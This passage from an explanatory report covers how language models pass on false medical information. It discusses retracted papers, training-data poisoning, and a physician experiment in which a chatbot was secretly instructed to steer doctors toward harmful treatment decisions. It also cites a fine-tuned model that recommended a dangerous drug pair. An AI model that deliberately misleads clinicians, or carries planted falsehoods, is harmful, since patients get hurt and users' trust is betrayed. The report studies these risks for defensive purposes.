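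Retracted papers pose a similar problem. A paper and its retraction are often separate documents, so a corpus may contain one without the other. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. In a test on 34,070 other articles, they made only 28 false claims of retraction. The few correct answers therefore can't all be guesses, although the models often gave wrong reasons. The tests did not measure whether the models also treated the retracted papers' claims as true.

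None of these studies reports how much of the medical text in a commercial training corpus is false or outdated. As a rough comparison, a language model found errors in 1.81% of general training documents in the check described earlier. That is about 1,800 times the 0.001% poison rate in the vaccine experiment, although the first figure counts documents with any error and the second counts tokens from deliberately false articles. Accidental errors are also more varied, which probably weakens their effect. Still, for a common myth or a recently reversed recommendation, accidental contamination may well outweigh anything an attacker could add.

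### Whether a doctor would notice

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader recognises the mistake, and doctors should be better at this than patients. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested 225 physicians from 42 countries on cases from their own field, neurocritical care, which is the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment with help from a chatbot.

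The same model assisted all the physicians. The researchers had instructed it to steer them towards the correct option in some cases and towards a harmful one in others. A panel of experts had decided in advance which options were correct and which were harmful. The physicians did not know about the instructions.

| Outcome | Model instructed to help | Model instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
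| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made harmful decisions with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic manipulation.

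The comparison probably overstates the damage relative to having no AI, because the helpful version also steered the physicians toward better decisions. Without assistance, more than 2% of their decisions might have been harmful and fewer than 83% correct. But a harmful rate of 49% among specialists is so high that the helpful version's benefit can hardly explain most of the gap.

A poisoned model would probably mislead doctors less consistently than the model in the experiment, which had instructions to pursue a harmful target at each tested decision and could adapt its arguments to the physician's replies. A model that has learned false text from the web is only more likely to write certain falsehoods, and its advice on many subjects would be sound. It may also contradict itself when a doctor rephrases the question, as some of Tian and Rizoiu's models did.

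The lowest dose in the vaccine experiment added about five harmful passages per hundred. If doctors followed half of them, they would make two or three more harmful decisions per hundred, compared with 47 in the physician experiment. Fine-tuning can produce a much more consistent effect, though. The version of GPT-4o that Yang and colleagues trained on harmful answers recommended the dangerous drug pair to 60% of patients.

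A low error rate may make each error harder to catch. Ordinary AI assistance often improves doctors' work, and *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that it reduced harm in a randomised study with 101 physicians and 606 case responses. A doctor who has seen a chatbot give good advice many times has good grounds to trust it and less reason to check its answers, including the rare wrong one. Nobody seems to have tested physicians with a model that was poisoned in training and misleads them only occasionally.

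Patients have even less knowledge to check an answer against. In research described by the University of Oxford (2026), people who used a chatbot made no better decisions about medical scenarios than people who relied on other methods, such as a web search or their own judgement. Participants often didn't know what information to give the chatbot, and its replies frequently mixed good and poor recommendations. Those models had not been deliberately poisoned, but if users can't pick out ordinary bad advice, they are unlikely to notice a planted falsehood among accurate statements.

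### Why harm is hard to observe

The bixonimania experiment was a documented, deliberate attempt to get a false medical claim into chatbots that the public uses. The OECD, an international organisation, lists it in its monitor of AI incidents as *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). But it isn't a confirmed case of data poisoning, because the false text may have reached the chatbots through search rather than training data. Osmanovic Thunström was trying to expose a weakness, and she consulted doctors and patients about how to avoid harm.

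It is much harder to tell whether anyone has maliciously poisoned a deployed medical model. People could trace bixonimania because the word existed nowhere else and its inventor explained what she had done. An attacker who made a real drug look safer than it is would leave no such clue. The model's answer would look like an ordinary mistake, and outsiders couldn't search for the source if the developer hadn't published the training data. The lack of a well-known case is therefore weak evidence that no attack has happened.

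Harm to patients would be difficult to see in health records as well. Suppose that 10% of the patients with some condition ask a poisoned chatbot about it, that poisoning adds five harmful answers per hundred, that half of the patients who get one follow it, and that one in ten of those has a complication as a result. Multiplying these invented figures gives

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00025

or one extra complication for every 4,000 patients. If 2% of patients have the complication anyway, the rate would rise to 2.025%. Researchers would need records from about five million patients who had been exposed to the poisoned model and five million who hadn't for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among a million patients with the condition, 250 would have been harmed.

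Even if large studies detected a rise in complications, the explanation could be a change in treatment or in how doctors record them. Medical records rarely show what patients asked a chatbot, and someone who avoids a useful treatment on its advice may never see a doctor about it. Investigators would have a better chance of finding the cause if chatbot companies stored the model version and any retrieved documents with each medical answer, because they could later put the same question to a clean model. Those records would contain sensitive health information, so keeping them would put users' privacy at risk.
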